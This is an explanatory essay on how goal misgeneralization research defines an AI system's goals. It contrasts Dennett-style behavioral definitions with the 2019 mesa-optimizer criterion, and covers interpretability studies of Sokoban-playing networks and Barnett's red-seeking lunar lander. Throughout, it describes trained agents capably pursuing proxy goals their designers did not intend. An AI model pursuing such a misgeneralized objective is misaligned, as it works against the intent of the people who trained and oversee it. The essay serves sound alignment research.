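# Behavioral definitions of goals in goal misgeneralization research and the mesa-optimizer criterion

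## Trained agents, goals and what changes at test time

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine learning system stays competent in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a goal other than the one its designers intended. Two groups of researchers demonstrated it in 2021 and 2022, in game-playing agents and later in language models. To describe the failure, they had to define what it means for a neural network to have a goal, and they defined the goal by behavior, as whatever the agent appears to be aiming at. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had looked for the goal in the network's internal workings.

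Most of these systems were trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. The designers build an environment, which consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions open to it, and the rules by which an action moves it from one state to the next. They also write a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 for reaching the exit of a maze and 0 for anything else. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. At the start of training, the network acts more or less at random. The reward function scores the results of its actions, and the learning algorithm adjusts the numbers to make actions that led to more reward more likely. A discount factor between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count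 for less, so a policy that reaches the exit quickly outscores one that wanders.

The reward function is part of the training procedure. Once training stops, the network's parameters stay fixed and it continues to map observations to actions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that its output no longer depends on the objective used to select it. If the agent then does something its designers would have scored at zero, training no longer corrects it.

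The world changes after training. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a factory controller that trains on episodes of fixed length and then runs in a plant where the episode never ends and the observations slowly drift. Researchers call such a change distribution shift, and they call the new situations out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the ones the agent saw in training.

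### Two ways to fail

A warehouse robot might learn to bring parcels to a packing table in a training hall where the table always stands under a green lamp.

- The warehouse dims its lights, and the robot turns in circles until its battery runs out.
- The warehouse moves the lamp to the loading dock, and the robot steers neatly around every obstacle and leaves its parcels at the dock.

Turning in circles is a capability generalization failure because the robot no longer does anything competent. The trips to the loading dock are goal misgeneralization because the robot still steers and carries as well as before, but goes to the wrong destination. The lamp served as a proxy for the table. The two were in the same place during training, so a robot that headed for the lamp received exactly the same reward as one that headed for the table. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only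 putting parcels on the table. In reward misspecification, by contrast, the designers reward the wrong behavior and the agent learns it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction and excludes cases where the model "breaks" or "acts randomly". A small change can cause a failure of capability. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues caused one by changing the contrast of the images that a game-playing agent received.

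Koch and colleagues care about the distinction because the two kinds of failure differ in how much harm they can do. An incompetent agent can cause a serious accident, and their example is a self-driving car that fails to brake. But an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective can steer toward states that are arbitrarily bad by the designers' measure, and it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. This argument is about systems that people might build, not the agents in their own experiments, which could not hurt anyone.

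They also list the conditions the failure requires. Training must be varied enough that the agent learns real skills instead of memorizing a sequence of moves that fails when anything changes. Some proxy must track the reward during training and then diverge from it. These conditions don't guarantee the failure. Whether the network follows the lamp or the table depends on its inductive biases, which are the ways the architecture and learning algorithm favor some solutions over others.

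### Goals as a way of predicting

Both groups borrowed their way of understanding statements like "the robot is after the lamp" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He argued for decades that we can understand such statements without examining a system's internal workings, even though they sound like claims about its mind.

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) begins with a person playing chess against a computer and describes three ways to predict the computer's next move. From the physical stance, the player uses the laws of physics to trace the machine's electrical state forward, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player ignores the wiring and follows the program step by step, but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player's best hope was the intentional stance, which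 meant assuming that the machine had information about the board, aimed at checkmate, and would choose the most rational move given both. People often take this stance toward animals. Anyone who sees a mouse with a cat on one side and cheese on the other can predict which way the mouse will go without having studied mice.

In 1971 Dennett thought it misplaced to doubt whether a computer really has beliefs and desires. Under his definition, all that matters is whether attributing them helps to explain and predict its behavior, and he called the decision to do so pragmatic, "not intrinsically right or wrong". Taken at face value, this means a goal is nothing more than what we can predict by attributing it. Philosophers call this kind of view instrumentalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), instrumentalists about belief regard belief attributions as useful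 but deny that there are definite facts about what people really believe. Dennett used the label himself for a while, but Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that he later called the word "a tactical error" and insisted that he had always been a realist of sorts.

His later texts mostly support him. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considers the objection that the intentional stance works on anything. One could say that a lectern in a lecture hall believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and desires above all to remain there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replies that this story adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and tailored the desires to fit. A goal attribution is justified only if it helps us predict something we otherwise couldn't. For Dennett, whether it does is an objective matter,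 even though anyone is free to decline the stance. He imagines Martians who can compute the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body, including the finger that dials the telephone to order 500 shares. They would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other finger movements would have placed the same order.

Dennett (1991) explains in *Real Patterns* what makes a pattern real. He prints frames of 900 black and white dots, made by repeating ten black and ten white and then adding some noise. A dot-by-dot list, the bit map, takes 900 bits. The description "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" takes far fewer if there are few exceptions. A pattern exists in the data if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone ever finds it. The description "heads for the lamp" would compress a log of thousands of the robot's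 small turns into four words and a list of exceptions. The log's compressibility is a fact about the robot's behavior, even if nobody ever watched the robot.

The view has an awkward consequence, which Dennett illustrates in the same paper with two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella. Their accounts agree broadly but differ in detail, and each observer treats his wrong predictions as noise. Dennett thinks both could predict well over the long run while disagreeing on something as grave as whether she will kill herself, with no deeper fact to make one of them right about what she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies this position as "soft" instrumentalism, on which beliefs are about as real as the equator, which isn't a physical line even though it is true that some countries lie on it. Dennett declined to choose between "realism" and "instrumentalism".

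Dennett's *True Believers* separates two claims that are also worth separating for trained networks. The first is that talk of beliefs and desires picks out a real pattern in behavior, and the second is that a matching pattern in the brain produces that behavior. Dennett regarded the first claim as confirmed beyond doubt. He thought the second was probably right in some version but still open, and one can doubt it without doubting the first. He did expect behavior and internal structure to be linked, since richer and more versatile behavior puts tighter constraints on the machinery inside. People interpret an object's behavior first, and they start to read its internal states as representations once the intentional stance works on it.

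### Reading a reward off behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is a mathematical counterpart to this exercise in machine learning. It works backward from a policy to the reward function that the policy would serve. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they also noted the difficulty that a large set of reward functions fits any observed policy.

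Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition that Ng and Russell derived. Let $R$ list the reward of each state, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ the same table for an agent that takes action $a$ everywhere. The policy is optimal for $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

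$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy. The difference in front of it compares the policy's own next step with taking action $a$ once and then returning to the policy. So the inequality requires that no one-step departure from the policy increases the expected total discounted reward from any state. An observer who knows the environment and the policy can solve the inequality for $R$, but far too many reward functions satisfy it.

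Some of the surplus is harmless. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequality, because every behavior is then equally good for the agent. Rescaling a reward, or adding the same constant to every state, doesn't change the agent's choices, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the same behavior as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can remove these ambiguities, and Amin and Singh treat them as a matter of representation.

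A more important ambiguity is what Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, which further experiments can reduce. For example, an agent in a grid with walls might always take a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x carries reward, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both hypotheses predict every move in that grid, but rearranging the walls can distinguish them. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y does carry reward. Another layout shows that the agent goes to y instead when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four.

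It can be severe with a single environment. They simulated ten-by-ten grids in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best method they tried using observations from only one grid was still off by more than 5 on some square. An experimenter who could freely rewire the environment could recover the reward to any chosen precision, in a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also find that sufficiently different environments help with a class of agents whose choices are partly random.

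These results assume that an agent has a definite reward function and acts on it optimally. That is a large assumption to make about a trained network, which may not be optimal for any simple reward. In that case, the observer may be closer to the position of Brown and Jones, with two imperfect descriptions and nothing further to decide between them.

The ambiguity also helps explain how goal misgeneralization happens, and Koch and colleagues draw this parallel. During training, the learning algorithm selects policies by their reward, and the lamp-seeking robot earns the same reward as the table-seeking one. Situations in which the two would behave differently appear only at test time.

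### From "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization"

Hubinger and colleagues published their paper on learned optimization in June 2019. In May 2021, Koch and colleagues posted a preprint on what they called objective robustness failures, a phrase they took from Hubinger. A revised version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in 2022 at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Shah and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind released their paper in October of that year. Rohin Shah had proposed the term "goal misgeneralization", and Koch and colleagues adopted it in their revision to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon and to prevent confusion with reward misspecification.

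The change of name did not settle a deeper disagreement about whether having an objective depends on a system's internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches over options and scores them by an objective represented inside it. They use the term "behavioral objective" for what a system's behavior appears to optimize, defined as the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, and distinguish it from the objective used in the internal search. Koch and colleagues adopt the term without requiring a search. Citing Dennett, they write that a system has a behavioral objective if describing it as pursuing that objective is useful for predicting what it does. Shah and colleagues also cite Dennett's intentional stance and state that their definition requires no internal representation of a goal.

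If a goal has to be found inside the network, nobody can report a case of goal misgeneralization without first understanding what the network computes. A behavioral definition requires only a few test runs, but the report can be no more specific than the tests. For example, if a warehouse robot has headed for a green lamp on every trip so far, its behavior fits both "heads for the lamp" and "heads for anything green".

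## The 2019 criterion: an explicit objective and an internal search

On a behavioral definition, the warehouse robot has the goal of reaching the lamp if the description "heads for the lamp" helps predict its trips. Hubinger and colleagues set a stricter test in 2019. They distinguished a system's purpose, which is what training has shaped it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. Every trained network has a purpose, because a learning algorithm adjusted it until it scored well, but it may have no goal.

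### What makes something an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines a system as an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of options, such as outputs, plans, policies or strategies, for ones that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Applying this definition to a network therefore requires finding in it the options, a search that selects among them by score, and the objective used to score them.

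A car's route planner meets the criterion. It generates possible routes, adds up the minutes each would take and returns the quickest. Its objective is explicit in the plainest sense, because a programmer can find the line of code that adds up minutes and change it to add up miles. The learning algorithms that train neural networks also meet the criterion, since they search through settings of a network's parameters for ones that perform better.

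A bottle cap does not meet the criterion. It keeps water in the bottle very well, but it runs no algorithm and compares no alternatives. The optimizer was the person who considered possible designs and chose the cap. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers generally belong in the same category, because training reduced their error rate but the classifiers themselves don't search for anything. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results alone can't show that it is one.

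A learning algorithm might produce a network that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below" that they use as the opposite of "meta". The objective its search uses is the mesa-objective. Designers write the reward function but not the mesa-objective, which training arrives at because it did well enough. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for the whole network and warn against picturing a small agent inside it.

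They also offer an analogy with evolution, which they don't expect to hold up under close scrutiny. Natural selection favors organisms that pass on their genes. Plants carry out heuristics that selection has already tested. Humans plan, often for things other than passing on their genes, as when a couple decides not to have children.

In 2019 nobody had an example of an agent that had learned such a search on its own. Hubinger and colleagues' closest example was TreeQN, an agent with a built-in search through imagined future states. They thought a sufficiently flexible network might learn something similar.

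### Red doors

Their illustration of how a mesa-objective could go wrong is a maze. An agent trains in mazes where all the doors happen to be red, and its reward function is

$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches a door, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In those mazes a different function assigns exactly the same rewards:

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches something red, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

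Then the designers move the agent to mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. If the agent's search scores options by $O_{\text{base}}$, the agent goes to the blue doors, and Hubinger and colleagues call it robustly aligned. If the search uses $O_{\text{alt}}$, the agent goes just as reliably to the red objects, and they call it pseudo-aligned. The inner alignment problem, as they define it, is the task of closing the gap between the reward function and the mesa-objective.

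The red object corresponds to the lamp in the warehouse. But an onlooker would see only where the agent walks, and an agent without an internal search could presumably walk to red objects too. Critics of the definition took up this possibility.

### The objective inside and the objective in behavior

Hubinger and colleagues knew that an objective can be inferred from behavior. They called such an objective the "behavioral objective" and explained why it wasn't enough for them.

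Arguably, everything has an objective that its behavior optimizes. If a reward function gives 1 for whatever a bottle cap in fact does and 0 for anything else, the cap is perfectly optimal under it, and a brick is perfectly optimal under the corresponding function. Such an "objective" is uninformative because it only restates the behavior. The same is true of the desire to stay where it is that Dennett's example attributes to a lectern, since that desire is made to fit what the lectern already does.

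"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that a mesa-optimizer's behavior is more likely than a non-optimizer's to look like the consistent pursuit of one objective, because its search systematically selects outputs for their score on the mesa-objective. In that case, the behavioral objective is worth knowing, and the mesa-objective explains it. The pursuit should also continue when the situation changes, because the network computes its actions from the mesa-objective each time.

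The 2019 criterion assumes that a system that searches has a coherent objective. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call this assumption reasonable but concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. This is a large concession because, as they write in the same footnote, their ultimate worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. If search isn't necessary, a network could consistently and skillfully pursue the wrong thing and still count as having no goal. If it isn't sufficient, the definition could flag a network that searches by standards that change from one situation to the next, even though it doesn't pursue any consistent outcome.

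### Why look inside at all?

Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, defended the definition in 2021 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research. He thought behavioral definitions such as Dennett's were little help in predicting how likely a given training process is to produce an optimizer, which was his question, though he didn't think they were necessarily wrong.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the score. Its inductive biases make it arrive at some internal structures more readily than others. Hubinger argued that estimating whether it will arrive at an optimizer requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside, such as how simple it is. A researcher can reason about the simplicity of "a search with an objective" but not of "something well described as an optimizer", which could be almost anything.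 Hubinger expected training to favor search because he considered it fairly simple and thought it generalizes well.

Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behavior. Each update moves the network toward better outputs, regardless of how it computes them, and researchers could say very little about networks' internals. Behavior might therefore be easier to predict. Training on an objective should yield something that behaves as if it were optimizing that objective, because that behavior scores best.

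Hubinger agreed with the premise. He considered it a problem with machine learning as practiced, and had looked for ways to train networks on their internal properties. But he replied that behavior in training leaves too much undetermined, and gave his own maze example. An agent trains in small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and is then put in larger mazes with the arrow at a random spot in the middle. The agent may be unable to solve larger mazes at all. If it can, it may go to the exit or to the arrow. An agent that seeks the exit and one that seeks the arrow behave identically in the small mazes, so selection on behavior can't favor either. The inductive biases must decide between them, and because the behavior is identical, those biases must be acting on the agent's internals.

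This seems right about forecasts. Two networks that behave identically on every training maze but differently later must differ internally, and nobody can predict the later difference from their training behavior. But this doesn't fully justify Hubinger's definition. The arrow-seeker and the exit-seeker could both run a search, or both be bundles of heuristics, so knowing that a network searches wouldn't tell us where it will go in the larger maze unless we also knew its objective. And someone who has already watched the agent walk to the arrow in the larger maze can tell which of the two it is without examining the network's internals.

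### A network that plays Sokoban

To find out what it would take to show that a trained network meets the definition, researchers have studied networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. The boards in these studies have an eight-by-eight playable area with four boxes and four target squares. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

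The networks use a design called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory consists of grids of numbers, called channels, that match the layout of the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and the network updates all of them three times before each move, mixing the numbers at each square with those at neighboring squares. The designers gave it neither a model of how the game responds to a move nor a search routine. It learns only from reward: 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

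These networks behave as if they plan. They solve more levels if they have to stay still for the first few steps, which gives them time to compute. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that a mechanism other than planning might produce the same effect, so they looked inside a network that solved 97.3% of the unseen levels in a standard test set.

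Their standard for planning requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. It is close to the 2019 definition but does not require an explicit objective.

### Reading a plan out of the activations

Bush and colleagues first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. For each square of the board, some probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or that it would never do so again. Others predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

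They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and have a maximum of 1. Probes given the second layer's activations at a single square scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction of box push, and about 0.82 or 0.83 for the agent's own steps. A probe given only the contents of that square on the board scored zero for three of the four push directions. This was a weak baseline, because one square of the board contains very little information. But with a three-by-three patch as input, the board probes still scored only about 0.4, while the activation probes scored 0.93 or higher.

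When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they tend to join into routes from particular boxes to particular targets. Bush and colleagues also used probes to predict which action the agent would take in two steps, in three steps and so on, but these did only slightly better than a baseline based on the board. The network seems to represent its plan as a set of routes rather than a numbered list of moves.

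A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so they went on to edit the activations. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. If $g$ is the list of activations at a square and $w_k$ is the vector that the probe has learned for the label $k$, the edit is

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with vectors from random, untrained probes. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type.

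| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, so the percentages for the trained probes look better than they are, especially for boxes in the first layer. The trained probes still outperformed the random edits by enough to show that the agent acts on these representations.

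Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a tougher version on a DRC network they had trained themselves, using about 24,000 data points from a standard set of hard levels. They moved the activations only far enough for the probe's score to pass a chosen threshold. Edits to the direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% on the looser measure. Apparently the network plans mainly for the boxes, and the agent's steps follow from that. The box probe also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, so the network's plans reach far ahead.

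### A plan is not yet a search

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished between a plan and a search in the 2024 paper. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A search generates several candidate plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. Someone who drives to work by the same roads every day has a plan but does not compare it with alternatives.

The researchers were confident that their network had a plan but concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search. If it compared plans by value, its activations should contain those values, and the researchers couldn't find them. A probe with access to a whole layer could recover the network's own estimate of its future reward, explaining between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variation, but a probe given only averages over the board did almost as well. They guessed that both probes were indirectly counting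 the squares the agent had yet to cross, which nearly determines the remaining reward. Probes that worked square by square did worse and showed no sign of separate values for rival plans. The network also didn't need more thinking time on levels where A*, a textbook search algorithm, has to examine more positions.

Bush and colleagues leaned toward the opposite view, mostly because they saw plans change. In one level, the arrows at first led a box down a short corridor to a target. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. A few updates later, new arrows had replaced them and led the box along a longer route. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target.

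They also devised a test that doesn't depend on reading arrows. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end. A second target is in the corridor's mouth, with a box right beside it. Pushing that box onto the nearer target earns an immediate point but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half the levels with no extra time to compute when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps of computation when it was fourteen squares long. We would expect this if the agent builds a route backward from the far end, a few squares at a time, and avoids sealing the corridor too early only if the route reaches the mouth before the agent moves.

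The plans change, and the changes take longer when the relevant fact is farther away. It remained unclear whether any part of the network compared plans by scoring them.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) moved from studying the activations to studying the weights that produce them. They examined the same trained network as in the 2024 paper and found that they no longer needed probes, because 59 of its 96 channels hold the plan directly. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

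To check this sorting, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps, so the network had to recompute it from the current view of the board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

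The network builds routes roughly as follows. Some weights mark the squares next to boxes and targets. Other weights extend these marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and more strongly in a straight line than around a corner. When a route runs into a wall, the wall square takes a negative value. The weights that extend routes then carry this value back along the route and erase its last stretch, so that an alternative can form. Where two routes would send a box off the same square in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger is left.

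Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by disrupting them. In one level, they changed the negative value at a wall to a positive one, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The edit kept the neighboring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for imminent moves, where negative values also serve other functions. They also built a level with two equally good routes, where normally only one stays active after a couple of steps. When they cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

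Based on this evidence, they announced that they had found an agentic mesa-optimizer. In the earlier paper, several of the same researchers had concluded that the same network probably did not search.

### Does it meet the definition?

The case that the network meets the 2019 definition is strongest for the requirement that there be options to search through. On the two-route level, the network represents competing routes at the same time and then settles on one. The 2024 study had looked for this and not found it. The competing routes are fragments overlaid on one map, whereas a textbook search would keep its candidates separate. But the 2019 definition puts few limits on what the options can be, so it would be odd to fail the network for this difference.

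The network also does a kind of scoring. It generally takes the route with the higher activation, and targets and walls raise or lower that activation. But the reward function penalized every step, so a faithful score would fall as a route gets longer, and this one doesn't. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each lacking its last two squares. The network took the 13-square route. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one lacked two, it took the short one. The network usually takes short routes because routes grow square by square and the short ones connect first.

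Someone who watched the agent play would infer that it prefers short routes, and could use that to predict its moves well, so the preference belongs in the behavioral objective. But the network doesn't compare routes by length, so the preference is missing from whatever we would call the mesa-objective. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this discrepancy benign, and they are right about this game.

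The explicit objective is the hardest part to find. Taufeeque and colleagues identify the activations of the path channels as the network's learned value function, but those activations are also the plan, whereas the car's route planner kept the routes separate from the minutes. The network's tendency to route boxes to targets lies in the weights that start and extend routes. Eight other channels respond mainly to the targets and track where they are. Whether this counts as an explicit objective depends on what "explicitly represented" means, which the definition leaves open. If it means only that something in the network represents the targets and steers the routes, the network qualifies. A stricter reading requires that someone could change one component and leave the search intact, as the programmer did with minutes and miles, and that the network would then route boxes to some other kind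 of square. Research on maze-running networks comes closer to that sort of edit.

Bush and colleagues had attributed a goal to their network in another way. They found that its plans consistently connected boxes to targets, then removed the agent from the board so that its actions could have no effect. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels these later faded for unknown reasons. This is good evidence about the goal of the route-building. But they obtained it much as in a behavioral study, by putting the system in an unfamiliar situation and inferring a goal from what it produced, except that they observed activations instead of moves.

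Even this much depended on the network being easy to study. It has only 1.29 million parameters, and its memory has the same shape as the board, so a route in the activations looks like a route on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues still couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, and they can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. They also caution that a different architecture or game may lead to a different algorithm.

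## The red-seeking lander and the case for dropping search

The 2019 definition drew objections within months. The critics mostly shared the worry that a trained system could end up with an objective of its own, but they doubted that it needed an internal search to do so. The debate took place in posts and comments on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked websites where AI safety researchers discuss work in progress, and two of the 2019 paper's authors joined in.

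### Do humans pass the test?

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Matthew Barnett pointed out that humans are supposed to be the prototype of a mesa-optimizer, since evolution selected them for passing on their genes and they pursue other things. But he thought they fail the definition, because most of their optimizing is implicit. He suggested that people consider at most three or four alternatives when making a decision, after heuristics have already done most of the optimizing. He also saw little reason to believe that the brain compares those alternatives against an explicit objective. By "explicit" he meant that one could easily extract the information, and he predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult.

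One commenter, Wei Dai, answered that the 9/11 attackers must have searched for plans that served an aim. Barnett granted that such deliberation might count, and that someone who lists possible actions and their costs in a spreadsheet and picks the cheapest certainly does. But he had in mind more typical behavior, such as walking around, looking for food or working at a job. Wei Dai also asked why an objective stored in the connections between neurons shouldn't count as explicit. Hubinger later told Vladimir Mikulik, one of his co-authors on the 2019 paper, that humans probably do count but are "fairly non-central" examples.

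Barnett also complained that the definition leaves out failures it should cover. A small network that only reacts to what is on the screen could learn to collect keys in a game that rewards opening chests, without doing any search. He preferred to worry about "malign generalization", a term he credited to Hjalmar Wijk. The term applies when designers train a system on one objective and the system then does something so bad that they would rather it had failed completely.

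Wei Dai wanted a realistic example that didn't involve a mesa-optimizer. Barnett admitted that he hadn't adequately argued the point and said there was about a 50% chance he would write up some examples.

### Three checks and a red crater

Barnett published one in January 2020. It uses the lunar lander, a simple simulated task for testing reinforcement learning. The agent fires thrusters to set a craft down on a landing pad and earns its reward for landing there. In Barnett's version, a landing pad is a patch of ground between two flags. The designers also happen to paint the pad red in every training episode, so an agent can collect the full reward by looking for red ground and ignoring the flags.

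Barnett imagined that training produces a policy that runs through the same three checks over and over:

- If the red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%.
- If the red ground is to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right one at 45%.
- If the red ground is directly below, run both at 35%.

The uneven thrust pushes the craft toward the red patch, and the lower setting lets it sink once it gets there. Then the designers send it to a site with a blue landing pad and a red crater. The craft steers to the crater and misses the pad.

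This policy has none of the parts that the 2019 definition requires. It doesn't generate alternatives to compare, predict where a thruster setting will take the craft, or score anything. A programmer could redirect it by changing "red" to "blue" in three places, much as one could swap minutes for miles in a route planner. But "red" appears only in a test of what the craft observes, and the policy never ranks outcomes by it. An easily edited target is therefore not enough to make an objective in the 2019 sense.

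From the outside, though, the flight to the crater looks just like that of an agent searching for ways to reach red ground. The lander flies as well as it did in training but goes to the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralization under a behavioral definition, but under the 2019 definition the lander has no mesa-objective and so nothing that could be misaligned.

The two agents would behave differently on a harder course. If a cliff stood between the craft and the red ground, an agent that searched might find a way over it, while an agent using the three checks would fly the craft into the rock. So "heads for red ground" describes Barnett's lander well only where steering straight at the target works.

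Barnett wrote the lander's rule by hand instead of training it, so the example isn't evidence of how often training produces such a policy, or of whether such a policy could do anything difficult. But it is meant as a counterexample to a definition, so it only has to be possible. Barnett conceded that "catastrophically" was a strong word for a craft that lands safely in a crater, and offered instead a lunar vehicle that drives into the red crater when it should have stayed still and waited for instructions.

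### Mistaken, or after something else?

Barnett first described the lander as "mistaken" about the state of the world, as if it took the crater for a landing pad. He then pointed out that this is an anthropomorphism. The lander located the red ground correctly, but the designers didn't want it to go there. One could equally well model it as having goals that run counter to theirs. He worried that people would find the word "mistake" reassuring. If the lander had got a fact wrong, it might correct itself as it learned more, but learning more about the terrain gives a red-seeking policy no reason to turn around.

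A commenter thought Barnett hadn't gone far enough. If we can describe the same lander as having either a false belief or a different goal, then talk of goals is probably anthropomorphic too, and credits the lander with dispositions it doesn't have. The commenter had no better vocabulary to suggest.

For an agent this simple, the objection is hard to resist. Dennett defended goal attributions on the grounds that they let us predict things we otherwise couldn't. Anyone who has read the three checks can predict every flight without attributing a goal to the craft, including the crash into the cliff, which we wouldn't expect if its goal were to reach red ground. But for someone who has only watched the craft land, "it goes to red ground" may be the best prediction available.

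So whether it makes sense to attribute a goal to the lander may depend on the observer. jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, accepts this and holds that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. Gordon Seidoh Worley commented that the same is true of whether anything "is" anything. If he is right, goals are no more observer-dependent than other categories, but that doesn't help anyone decide whether to attribute one to the lander.

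### "Just optimization"

Barnett expected readers to reply that only very simple agents work like this. He asked them to imagine an agent with the lander's outer loop, which recognizes a situation and runs the matching routine, but with much more powerful routines. One might prove a theorem and another might compute the fastest route to Paris. He saw no fundamental limit on how competent such an agent could become, and it could still fail as the lander does, by running the wrong routine for the situation.

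A commenter objected that finding the fastest route to Paris must involve search. Barnett agreed, but said that this search isn't the misaligned part. The route-finder returns a good route to Paris, and the problem is that the outer loop set Paris as the destination.

The commenter also described an agent that cries and flails when in pain, and that moves forward and grins when it sees an attractive mate. In all other situations, it searches for the action it expects to yield the most grandchildren. Deleting the first two rules would hardly change what matters about this agent, so a few if-statements around a search don't seem to stop the agent from being an optimizer. This argument is convincing for an agent with one general search that governs nearly everything it does, but Barnett's agent has many narrow searches, and none of them evaluates the overall result of the agent's behavior.

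Hubinger had already said that the models he worried about most search internally, at least to the extent that humans do, though he was uncertain about this. He now replied that Barnett was describing "just optimization where the objective is determined by a switch statement". A switch statement is code that picks one of several branches. In his view, an objective can have a separate piece for each situation.

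Barnett answered with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It seems simpler to say that this person is following a conditional instruction than that they are maximizing the probability of being a doctor in worlds where the coin lands heads and a lawyer in worlds where it lands tails, which is an unnatural thing to maximize. Anyone can rationalize an objective for any agent after the fact. Later in the exchange, he gave the example of a calculator, which can be described as maximizing the probability of outputting whatever its source code makes it output.

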